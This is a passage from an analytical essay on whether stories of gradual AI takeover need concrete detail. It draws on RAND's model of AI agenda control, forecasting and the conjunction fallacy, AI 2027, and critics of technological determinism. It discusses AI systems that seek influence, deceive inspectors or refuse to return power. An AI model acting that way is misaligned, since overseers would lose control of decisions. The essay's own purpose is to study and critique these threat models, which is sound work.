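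The threshold appears every time, which Sahoo treats as a sign of robustness, but the equation has no term for recovery. A government could hire and train a thousand analysts and $C$ would not rise, so the model assumes the irreversibility it is supposed to demonstrate. The supporting data are also doubtful. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and that its share of all federal spending fell from about 86 to about 52 per cent. If $150 billion had been 86 per cent, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion, but it was well over $2 trillion. One source for the rate at which unused skills fade is a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, studied short-term memory rather than skills and found no decay over time.

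Sahoo doesn't name a government or a system, but the decision is clear, and so is the reason nobody corrects it. The example adds a mechanism, because each bad budget makes the next one harder to recognise. It still needs evidence, and an explanation of why a government that noticed the problem couldn't hire people again.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research institute RAND, take a more careful approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to identify three ways AI could reduce people's part in decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree.

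A five-person council that decides by majority illustrates the difference between disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and agenda control. Any three members can settle a vote, so the council has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. In disenfranchisement, people lose their seats. If the council shrinks to three members, any two can settle a vote, so three minimal coalitions remain. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain seats. If they take two of the five, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people. In agenda control, all five members are human and the voting rules stay the same, but an AI chooses which three of fifty proposals they see.

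Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of these. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he explains that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. Counting seats wouldn't reveal agenda control either. He suggests watching how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He and Moon also recommend a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide important matters, and tests of whether an organisation could still take its decisions back.

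The model is meant to apply to any decision-making group, so its users have to specify the deployer and the decision. Agenda control still adds something, because it explains how an error can last without anyone hiding it from an inspector or refusing an order. Human officials already control agendas in a similar way. The Robodebt proposal that Cabinet approved did not mention income averaging, so Cabinet could hardly object to it.

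Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not get their power back. They may have lost the skills to use it, AI may be too expensive to remove from everything it runs, and AI systems in control would have to decide to return it. The last reason depends on AI that refuses to give up power, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues wanted to avoid. Moon and Boudreaux define the end of the process as a single minimal coalition that decides everything. Either a human dictator or a group of AI systems could satisfy that definition, so the model can measure how concentrated power has become without answering Davidson's question about who ends up holding it.

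## Does adding detail make a forecast less likely to be true?

Near the end of *What failure looks like*, Christiano answers critics who want more detail by writing that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". More broadly, he expects things to go badly if machine learning routinely produces influence-seeking systems and people can't select against them, whatever the exact order of events.

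He is right about the probability. According to the conjunction rule, one of the basic laws of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

A and B together can't be more likely than B alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is $0.7^5$, or about 17 per cent, even though each step is more likely than not.

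Suppose there are four independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance that none of them happens is $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 34 per cent. The claim that at least one happens is disjunctive, meaning that it is true if any one of several things happens. It is twice as likely as the five-step story, although each step of the story looked far more likely than any of the routes.

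Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver's article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* uses the article as an example of the general mistake of listing the stages an outcome has to pass through and multiplying their probabilities to get a tiny total. Six even chances multiply to just under 2 per cent, but a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should go up. A sceptic can make almost any story look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and treating them as independent. But if the first step of the five-step story has a 70 per cent chance and each later step has a 90 per cent chance once the previous one has happened,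 the total is 46 per cent.

### Why detailed stories convince people

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a plain one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the same mistake when they rated the two statements on a scale.

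Tversky and Kahneman think people answer such questions by judging how well a description fits. Feminism fits Linda, so adding it makes the whole description seem more likely. People still made the error when they could win money. In another experiment, students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those who played for real money, 65 per cent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the opening green, even though the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does.

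Their forecasting experiments are closer to stories about AI. In 1982 they asked students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the next year. The average answer was 2.2 per cent. Other students gave an average of 3.1 per cent for a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. Professional forecasters did no better. One group put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent. Another put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension at 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

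Those two figures can't both be right, but the lower one may be less accurate. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland learned of a plausible cause from the version that mentioned it. That is a good reason for them to raise their estimate of a suspension. Similarly, a detailed AI story may be very unlikely but still show a reader a route to loss of control that she had overlooked, which gives her a reason to take the broad claim more seriously. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can show an outcome to be feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

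They also designed their problems to provoke the error, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary life. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 per cent did. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, retested the Linda problem and found that significantly fewer people broke the rule when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly.

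Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, turned these findings into advice for people who read about the future. Every added detail needs its own evidence, so readers should ask how the author knows each one. He imagines a story in which China breaks an arms-control agreement and a nanotechnology war follows, and asks how the author knows it will be China. An Alignment Forum page also titled *Burdensome Details* adds that the details a writer makes no claim about "can be summed over". A story that doesn't name the country, for example, comes true whichever country breaks the agreement, and Christiano's defence relies on this reasoning.

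In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai argued that AI could lead to disaster in so many separate ways that even a story as broad as Christiano's might not cover most of the risk. In one scenario he thought it missed, groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AIs, and each builds its own version of utopia, some of them terrible. In another, AI-managed companies merge because they don't have the coordination problems that people have, until one AI runs a whole country's economy and then turns on humanity. He feared that a vivid story about one risk would lead readers to think it was the main danger, or the only one. If so, the detail that critics wanted would have misled readers even if Christiano had got it right.

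### Does the defence work?

Under the conjunction rule, Christiano doesn't have to name a country, a company or a year. But a broad claim still needs at least one route that remains plausible when examined. A guard who warns that someone could rob a museum doesn't have to predict which window the thief will use, but he has to know of some way in. If the director checks every entrance he suggests and finds them all secure, she has good reason to doubt him, though they may both have missed one.

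Tversky and Kahneman note that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. If a machine has 20 parts and each has a 3 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 46 per cent. An engineer who considers the parts one at a time will find each failure unlikely and may wrongly conclude that the machine is safe.

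But adding up the probabilities of different routes works only if the routes are separate. Christiano had classed AI propaganda as a separate problem from the one he was describing, but Wei Dai saw it as an extreme case of getting what you can measure. If researchers can't agree on which routes are distinct, they can't add up the probabilities.

The routes may also share a cause. Suppose the four routes still have a 10 per cent chance each, but none can happen unless training routinely produces influence-seeking systems, which has a 20 per cent chance. If it does, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5^4)$, or about 19 per cent, well below the 34 per cent for fully independent routes. Adding more routes of this kind could never raise it above 20 per cent. Christiano's broad claim is also conditional on a premise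 about influence-seeking systems, so evidence about that premise matters more than the number of routes.

His story also requires every means of correction to fail, and leaving out details doesn't remove that conjunction. Leaving out the trigger does little harm, because almost any proxy could start a gradual catastrophe, but leaving out the reason that correction fails is much worse.

Summing over the missing details also assumes that the outcome would be much the same whatever those details were, and Richard Ngo doubted this. When Wei Dai asked whether influence-seeking systems would eventually be able to cause a catastrophe together, Ngo answered that they probably would, but that it depended on "a lot of messy details about reality". His examples included how the balance between attack and defence changes, what proportion of powerful systems are mostly aligned, and whether influence-seeking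 systems are willing to take risks. These details affect the probability of the broad claim, so a writer who leaves them out has to say how much difference they make.

### The chance to be marked wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim has more content the more it rules out, so claims with more content are less probable. "It will rain somewhere next year" is almost certainly true but doesn't help a couple plan their wedding. "It will rain here on Saturday afternoon" is much less likely to be true, but it gives the couple a reason to hire a tent, and it can be checked by Saturday evening. On this view, Christiano's point that a precise story is improbable doesn't count against telling one.

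Tversky and Kahneman write that a hypothesis has to risk refutation to be valuable, but that it loses value if refutation is nearly certain. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent may be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took that risk on a large scale in *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027 with many numerical predictions. They found claims about the future "frustratingly vague", so they tried to be as concrete as possible, while accepting that this meant depicting one of many possible futures. They also planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which partly addresses Wei Dai's worry.

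The scenario describes a fast takeover. AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within 2027, and in the darker of the two endings it soon takes control. So the scenario doesn't supply the steps missing from the 2019 account, but it shows what a writer gains by being specific.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the scenario with what happened. They scored each quantity by how fast it had moved relative to their prediction, so a score of 0.5 meant half the predicted speed. Overall, the quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The result depends partly on the method of averaging, since counting every prediction separately, instead of grouping them into categories,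 gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent in the original grading. They considered this a worse indicator but published it anyway, which matters because they were grading their own predictions.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, could also identify particular mistakes. It told a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The research organisation METR had not yet published a study suggesting that AI slowed them down when the group made that estimate. Outsiders can check the scenario too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that it greatly overestimates the length of the research tasks AI can complete. Whether or not he is right, he and the forecasters disagree about a number. Nobody could check Christiano's law-enforcement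 example in the same way, because it contains no date or quantity.

A forecaster who makes precise claims can also revise them publicly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Christiano has also made dated predictions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

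A long scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but it can still be right about a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026 a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. The verdict is a friendly one, since the blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. But it shows why checking a scenario's predictions one by one is more useful than asking whether the whole scenario came true.

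Detail did mislead some readers about the date. A scenario has to pick a year, and readers can easily take it for the year its writers expect. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. If, for example, a forecaster gave 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 15 per cent chance, and every later year less, 2027 would be the most likely year but would still have an 80 per cent chance of being wrong.

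The grades also cover only the early part of the scenario. Its two endings start from roughly the same premises, so even a perfect score for 2025 wouldn't show which ending was more likely. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues more generally that a year without a catastrophe fits a model in which one is coming as well as it fits one in which none is coming, so such a year gives no reason to prefer either model.

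A reply to *Unprecedented Catastrophes* points out that people who disagree about AI catastrophe base their arguments on models of algorithms, economics and so on, which everyday evidence can test. This seems right, provided the writer has spelled out the model. Christiano's 2021 story about sensors can partly be tested this way, because developers can check for the early frauds it describes without knowing which company or year it is about.

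## Can anyone foresee the details of a transformative change?

Christiano argues from the conjunction rule that a detailed story would probably be wrong. A stronger defence is that nobody could write the right one, because a transformation depends on discoveries and decisions that people haven't made yet. On this view, expecting the 2019 account to specify who deploys which system is like expecting somebody in 1890 to name the largest airline of the next century. Most of the arguments for this view are older than the debate about AI, and several come from writers discussing Marx, sociology or technology policy.

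### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper made the classic case in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant theories that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to predict what comes next, such as Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. His argument, outlined in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, has two premises:

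1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.

It follows that nobody can predict the future course of history. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development to base predictions on, and historicism fails.

The first premise is hard to dispute. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this wasn't a logical proof, but said he had worked one out elsewhere,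 showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only because Popper defines future knowledge as whatever people don't know yet. Suppose a professor tells a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still concludes that unforeseen knowledge will probably shape history, as it always has. But that is a generalisation from the past, and it leaves room for partial foresight. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

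Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that social scientists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough gives the example of an economist forecasting the effect of a particular tax cut over the next year, but he thinks confidence in such forecasts runs out well before 50 years.

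Much of the 2019 account has this conditional form, since it describes what follows if developers fail at intent alignment. Popper's argument doesn't affect that part, but it does affect the claim that nobody will find a remedy in time, because a remedy would be new knowledge.

McDonough's main illustration is Malthus's failed prediction that finite resources and a growing population would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. Someone who predicts that every means of correcting AI will fail is in a similar position, since some of those means don't exist yet. Shah's more optimistic expectation that people will use AI to improve their own reasoning also depends on tools that nobody had built when he wrote. Popper's argument therefore gives everybody a reason to be less confident,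 and someone who uses it to excuse missing steps in a story can't also treat the ending as certain.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and change their practices to avoid a revolution. If a warning about AI worked the same way, the catastrophe wouldn't happen, and it would be hard to tell whether the writer had been wrong or useful.

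### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a more vivid version of the second premise, which he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises that nobody is *going* to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

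MacIntyre restricts the argument to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could predict flying machines because his readers already understood flying, from birds, and machines.

Most of the details critics want from the 2019 account are of Verne's kind, combinations of familiar things. A writer in 2019 didn't need to invent anything to describe a police department that lets software decide which complaints to pursue. The wheel is a better justification for leaving out the trick a very capable system would use to fool its inspectors. Christiano's 2021 story only hints at such a trick, which seems fair, since no writer could fully explain a deception that no person could understand. But even the Stone Age forecaster could have said that people wanted an easier way to move heavy loads, and that a group that found one would have an advantage over its neighbours.

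MacIntyre adds that people can't predict choices they haven't made yet, that rivals deliberately mislead each other, and that small accidents can have huge effects. He also describes a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, even though Lee, a far better general, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will fight, on what ground and for how long, whereas Lee didn't know he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. Like the player, Catherine Holmes had hindsight, so she could name the departments behind Robodebt. Someone writing now about AI in the 2030s can't name the companies or ministers that will be involved.

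But MacIntyre thinks a good deal of social life is predictable. People keep to schedules, many statistics are stable from year to year, and in nineteenth-century Britain and Germany a person's class largely determined their schooling. He says even the best generalisations in social science have exceptions and hold only "characteristically and for the most part". One generalisation of this type is that a police chief with a crime target will favour whatever lowers the reported figure. Clarke's CompStat example suggests it is a decent one, and a writer could use it before the event.

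### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma in controlling technology. In a technology's early stages, people could control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to the groups that develop an interest in keeping the technology. For example, once a town has built its houses miles from its shops because everyone drives, residents, builders and shopkeepers will all oppose a ban on cars.

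Collingridge's argument supports the gradual story more than Popper's does, because it gives a general reason why errors last. It also fits Clarke's point about closing the medical schools. But Collingridge says only that late control is expensive and difficult, while Christiano's story requires it to fail. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals came late in Collingridge's sense and still succeeded.

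The dilemma is also hard to reconcile with confident warnings. Someone who cites it to explain why they can't describe the harm is implying that people also know too little at this stage to be sure the harm is coming.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work. Unlike theorists of autonomous technology, Collingridge didn't think that technology runs itself. He spent much of his book on remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies that are easy to change later, like many small units instead of a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling add that avoiding big mistakes may require only knowledge of a *class* of similar decisions, which can exist before anybody has experience with the new technology. There is plenty of this knowledge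 about governments that automate decisions. Robodebt, for example, had been running for years when Christiano published his post.

### The stronger chess player

In Yudkowsky's comparison, the steps can be unpredictable even when the end is predictable. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he says he can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. He would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, because all he can do is look for the best move himself. But believing that Kasparov is the better player amounts to predicting that the game will end in one of the positions where Kasparov has won. Vastly many positions fit that prediction, but vastly many others would prove it wrong, so it is abstract rather than vague. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport can't predict the turns, but she can expect to arrive.

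People arguing about AI online have extended this to the claim that one can know advanced AI will destroy humanity, or save it, without knowing how. Yudkowsky's own wording is more careful. He says he knows what Kasparov wants "within the confines of the chess board". The rules of chess define a win and the legal moves, and a long record of games shows how good Kasparov is. In a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, Popper says that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. People have seen many chess games but no earlier transition to AI more capable than themselves. Clarke's New Zealand and Duvenaud's aristocracy are attempts to find comparable cases in the past.

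The outcome also depends on the starting position. Kasparov would probably lose to the weaker grandmaster if he had to begin without his queen. People begin the AI transition in control of the courts, the armies and the power supply, so a forecaster has to say how much of this control they would have given up before the contest began. This is close to Ngo's question about how powerful each AI system would be.

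Chess also has one player on each side, whereas the gradual stories involve many systems with different goals, so no single aim determines the outcome. The comparison therefore fits the older stories, in which one system takes over, better than it fits either part of the 2019 account.

In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that coins do the same thing without any intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 100 tosses will produce between 40 and 60 heads about 96 per cent of the time. Coins are a better model of Part I than Kasparov is. Suppose managers face 1,000 separate choices between a person and an AI system, and competition gives the AI a 55 per cent chance each time. There is a more than 99 per cent chance that the AI will win most of them, and a forecaster can predict that without knowing what any particular manager will decide.

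She does need evidence that the coin is biased and a reason why nobody would replace it. The calculation assumes that the choices are independent and the odds stay the same, but a law requiring a person to approve each decision would change the odds for all later choices at once. The model can therefore leave out the individual decisions, but not the reason such a law never passes or doesn't work.

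### Nuclear energy

Forecasts about nuclear energy show which parts of a transformation people managed to foresee. In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists on the American bomb project at the University of Chicago wrote the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They argued that other countries would soon build their own bombs, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapon.

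Civilian forecasts came later. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said he expected the next generation to have electricity too cheap to meter. By the early 1970s the Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000.

| Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals overcome the American head start in three or four years (1945) | Widely known physics, capable Soviet scientists, and a strong motive | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
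| Rivals draw level in eight to ten years (1945) | A guess about relative effort | The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in the late 1970s |
| Without international control, American cities risk sudden destruction (1945) | An arms race, and no defence against the bomb | No such attack so far |
| Electricity too cheap to meter (1954) | Hopes for technical progress | Never happened |
| About 1,000 American reactors by 2000 (early 1970s) | Continued rapid growth in demand | 104 |

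The committee was most accurate about constraints and pressures. It recognized that the physics was no secret and that the Soviet Union would badly want a bomb. It didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was passing the design to Moscow. His spying probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the committee's reasoning didn't depend on it.

Strauss ignored a constraint that others could see. Guy Suits, General Electric's research director, was warning in the early 1950s that atomic power would be expensive. If fuel accounts for $30 of a $100 electricity bill, free fuel still leaves $70 to pay for the power station, the cables and the staff. The Commission's later forecast failed mainly because building costs rose and demand grew more slowly than expected. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, whose date and place nobody could have predicted, made things worse, but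 utilities had already begun cancelling reactors.

The committee was right about the race but couldn't tell how it would end. It did not foresee submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, or how leaders would behave in particular crises. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove that it was wrong to fear one. In this case the committee could predict the pressures but not whether they would lead to catastrophe. This is a difficulty for the 2019 account, which is most convincing about the pressures.

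### What the reply excuses

On the first question, who deploys which system, a writer can't be expected to foresee the company or the model, but should still say what kind of organisation it is, what it wants and whom it answers to. The Franck committee named two governments and explained what each would want, though it had the advantage of writing only weeks before the event. Christiano could have said whether his police force was a town department or an interior ministry.

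The reply is strongest on the second question, which decisions go wrong. Those depend on choices managers haven't made yet, on accidents, and on technical tricks nobody has discovered. A writer can still describe the type of decision, as Christiano did in his 2021 story, where people penalise only the failures they find.

The argument that nobody can foresee the details helps least with the third question, why the errors are not corrected. A writer can honestly say that nobody knows whether the courts or the press would cope, but then she can't conclude that they would fail. MacIntyre's wheel argument may excuse her from describing a deception beyond human understanding, but not from discussing institutions that already exist. Ngo asked why surveys wouldn't reveal what the police were hiding. A writer in 2019 could have tried to answer him, because there were already surveys and officials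 who ignored them.

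## Were earlier theories of runaway technology faulted for the same reason?

People wrote about societies losing control of their machinery long before modern AI. Historians and sociologists often criticized these writers for leaving out the people making the decisions. They usually call this fault technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The argument ran for decades, so it gives some idea of which missing details matter.

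### Ellul's police

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and professor of law, published *The Technological Society* in French in 1954. It is about technique, by which he meant any method that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient available. This includes machines, but also bookkeeping, advertising and athletic training. Ellul thought that once people can measure which method works best, they no longer really choose. If surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, they start performing it without anyone deciding whether such operations should exist. He also thought that techniques cause problems, which people solve with more techniques, so the number of techniques keeps growing.

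Ellul's account of the police is close to the one Christiano gave 65 years later. He argued that police who want to be certain of catching criminals must supervise everybody, because they can't know in advance who will commit a crime. He concluded that better police methods tend to turn a whole country into a kind of prison camp, and insisted that this can happen without any party or government wanting it. He didn't say which police force would go first, who would approve its budget, or why judges and voters would allow it. In many countries the police still need a warrant to tap a telephone, decades after tapping became easy.

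In a foreword to the American edition, Ellul wrote that he didn't deny that individuals act freely, but that their choices are invisible at the level of generality he was working at. He also listed events that would prove him wrong, including enough people recognising the threat and deciding to change course. His critics wanted to know why people wouldn't do that. Ellul answered that propaganda, entertainment and schooling would adapt people to the system. This answer gives a reason but doesn't identify any particular propagandist or school.

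### Drift and reverse adaptation

Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, examines theories like Ellul's and tries to say more exactly how people lose control. He accepts that inventors can't foresee everything. Valdemar Poulsen couldn't have known all the uses people would find for magnetic recording, and Philo Farnsworth had little idea what television would mean for society. But Winner doubts that this explains most of the damage. Anyone could have predicted that cities would get louder, and officials could have limited the noise before it harmed people's health. They didn't, and residents were both surprised and helpless. Winner calls this technological drift.

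According to Winner, people allow drift because they expect technology to do more than its makers intend, and they usually welcome the extra results. They accept the harmful ones as an unavoidable part of progress, and regard anyone who wants to know the results in advance as backward. He calls this pattern "voluntary determinism" because people could steer technology but have decided not to ask where it is taking them.

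Winner also explains why nobody corrects the errors. In the usual picture of democracy, people who see a threat to their interests organise and bargain. But people often don't know that a technology threatens them until it has already polluted their air or taken their privacy. By then the effects may be irreversible, and they can only ask for compensation. Winner compares this to closing the barn door after the horses have left. Some of his contemporaries proposed more research on the effects of new technology, and government help so that the people affected could organise earlier. He was not persuaded, because he thought the trouble lay in how people understood choice and control, which more data wouldn't change.

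Winner's mechanism is more specific than Ellul's, but one of his examples, air pollution, has turned out better than he feared. The amount of lead in American air has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1980, mainly because regulators took it out of petrol. That stopped the damage, though it came late, and the children who had already breathed the lead didn't get their health back.

His other main idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. The audio magazine Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, notes that Ellul and the sociologist Robert K. Merton had described the same thing. Merton wrote that technique turns ends into means and means into ends. Winner was thinking of large organisations, which influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, look for new missions that suit the equipment they already own, and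 encourage the needs they serve.

Suppose a town buys cameras to catch car thieves, and car theft falls. The cameras still cost money, so the police start using them to fine people for littering. After a few years, residents think of a good neighbourhood as one with few recorded offences. They have come to want what the system measures, so nobody sees an error to correct. In most stories about proxies, people still want something other than what the system pursues.

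That would explain well why an error lasts, but it is hard to check. Someone whose values have drifted to fit the cameras looks much like someone who has thought about litter and changed her mind. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a record of what the town wanted from the cameras before it bought them, and some evidence of why people's views changed.

### Heilbroner's two questions

The economist Robert Heilbroner tried to make determinism precise enough to test. His article *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) starts from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asks whether technologies arrive in a fixed order, and whether each one imposes a particular kind of society. The article renewed the debate among historians of technology, according to Smith (1994) in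 *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that reprints it.

Heilbroner thinks technology develops in a rough order, at least in societies that want to develop it. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. An age can only build what its knowledge and industries allow. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Heilbroner admits that he knew of no empirical studies of the question, and that any sequence of events can easily seem inevitable in hindsight.

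Heilbroner's answer about society is more limited. The hand-mill suited craftsmen who worked at home and kept their own hours. The steam-mill needed people at the factory whenever the machines were running, with managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had the same kind of factories without the capitalists. He also quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who replied to engineers claiming that the typewriter had brought women into offices that Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settles for what William James called "soft determinism". He was confident that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge of them.

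This was a good forecast for 1967, and it went as far as he thought anyone could predict from technology. He could describe the work people would do, but not who would have power over them. The gradual AI stories are mostly about who has power, so soft determinism isn't enough to support them.

### The bicycle

The sharpest criticism came from sociologists in the 1980s. In a 1984 article, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the social construction of technology, which explains a machine's form by the groups of people who used it, sold it or objected to it. In their best-known case, the bicycle, they argued that the steady progress from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the modern machine appears only in hindsight.

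In the 1870s bicycle makers attached the pedals directly to the front wheel, so one turn of the pedals took the rider as far as the wheel's circumference. A 60-inch wheel covers about 4.8 metres in a turn, and a 30-inch wheel half that. Makers built bigger front wheels to make bicycles faster, which put the rider high up and almost directly over the axle. If the wheel hit a stone, he could go head first over the handlebars.

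Young men with money and nerve liked this, because riding such a machine was a way to show off. Many women and older men saw it as unsafe for them to ride, and long skirts made it more dangerous for women. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups disagreed about whether the bicycle worked at all, since it worked very well for showing off but badly for getting to the shops.

Makers tried many solutions, including tricycles and a bicycle with the small wheel at the front. In 1879 Harry Lawson produced a bicycle with a chain driving the back wheel. The chain let a 30-inch wheel turn twice for each turn of the pedals, so the rider covered the same 4.8 metres while sitting close to the ground. Lawson's machine had most of the features of a modern bicycle, but it sold poorly.

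In 1888, John Boyd Dunlop introduced an air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Vibration was a problem on low bicycles, but large wheels rolled over most bumps, and sporting cyclists thought the fat tyres looked ridiculous. After racers on air tyres began to win in 1889, sporting cyclists adopted them for speed rather than comfort. A low bicycle with air tyres was both safer and faster than a penny-farthing, so groups that had wanted different machines could accept the same one. Pinch and Bijker date the whole process from 1879 to 1898.

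Their history, unlike Ellul's, identifies who wanted each design, why, and what changed their minds. It also shows that mechanics alone didn't decide the outcome, since a safe design was available years before people wanted it. But air tyres were faster, and after 1889 a racer who preferred solid ones would have lost. Winner replied in a 1993 essay that sociologists of this school study the groups with a say in a design and neglect those who have to live with the results. A pedestrian who disliked bicycles could keep walking, while the people in Christiano's story can't opt out of the police.

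Historians raised similar objections. In 1962 Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped create feudalism. In his account, it let a horseman strike with a lance without falling off, so the Franks built a class of mounted warriors and gave them land to support them. Reviewing White's book the next year, Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused him of determinism on thin evidence. The Anglo-Saxons also had stirrups but never built their army around cavalry, so the stirrup can't have been enough by itself to create feudalism.

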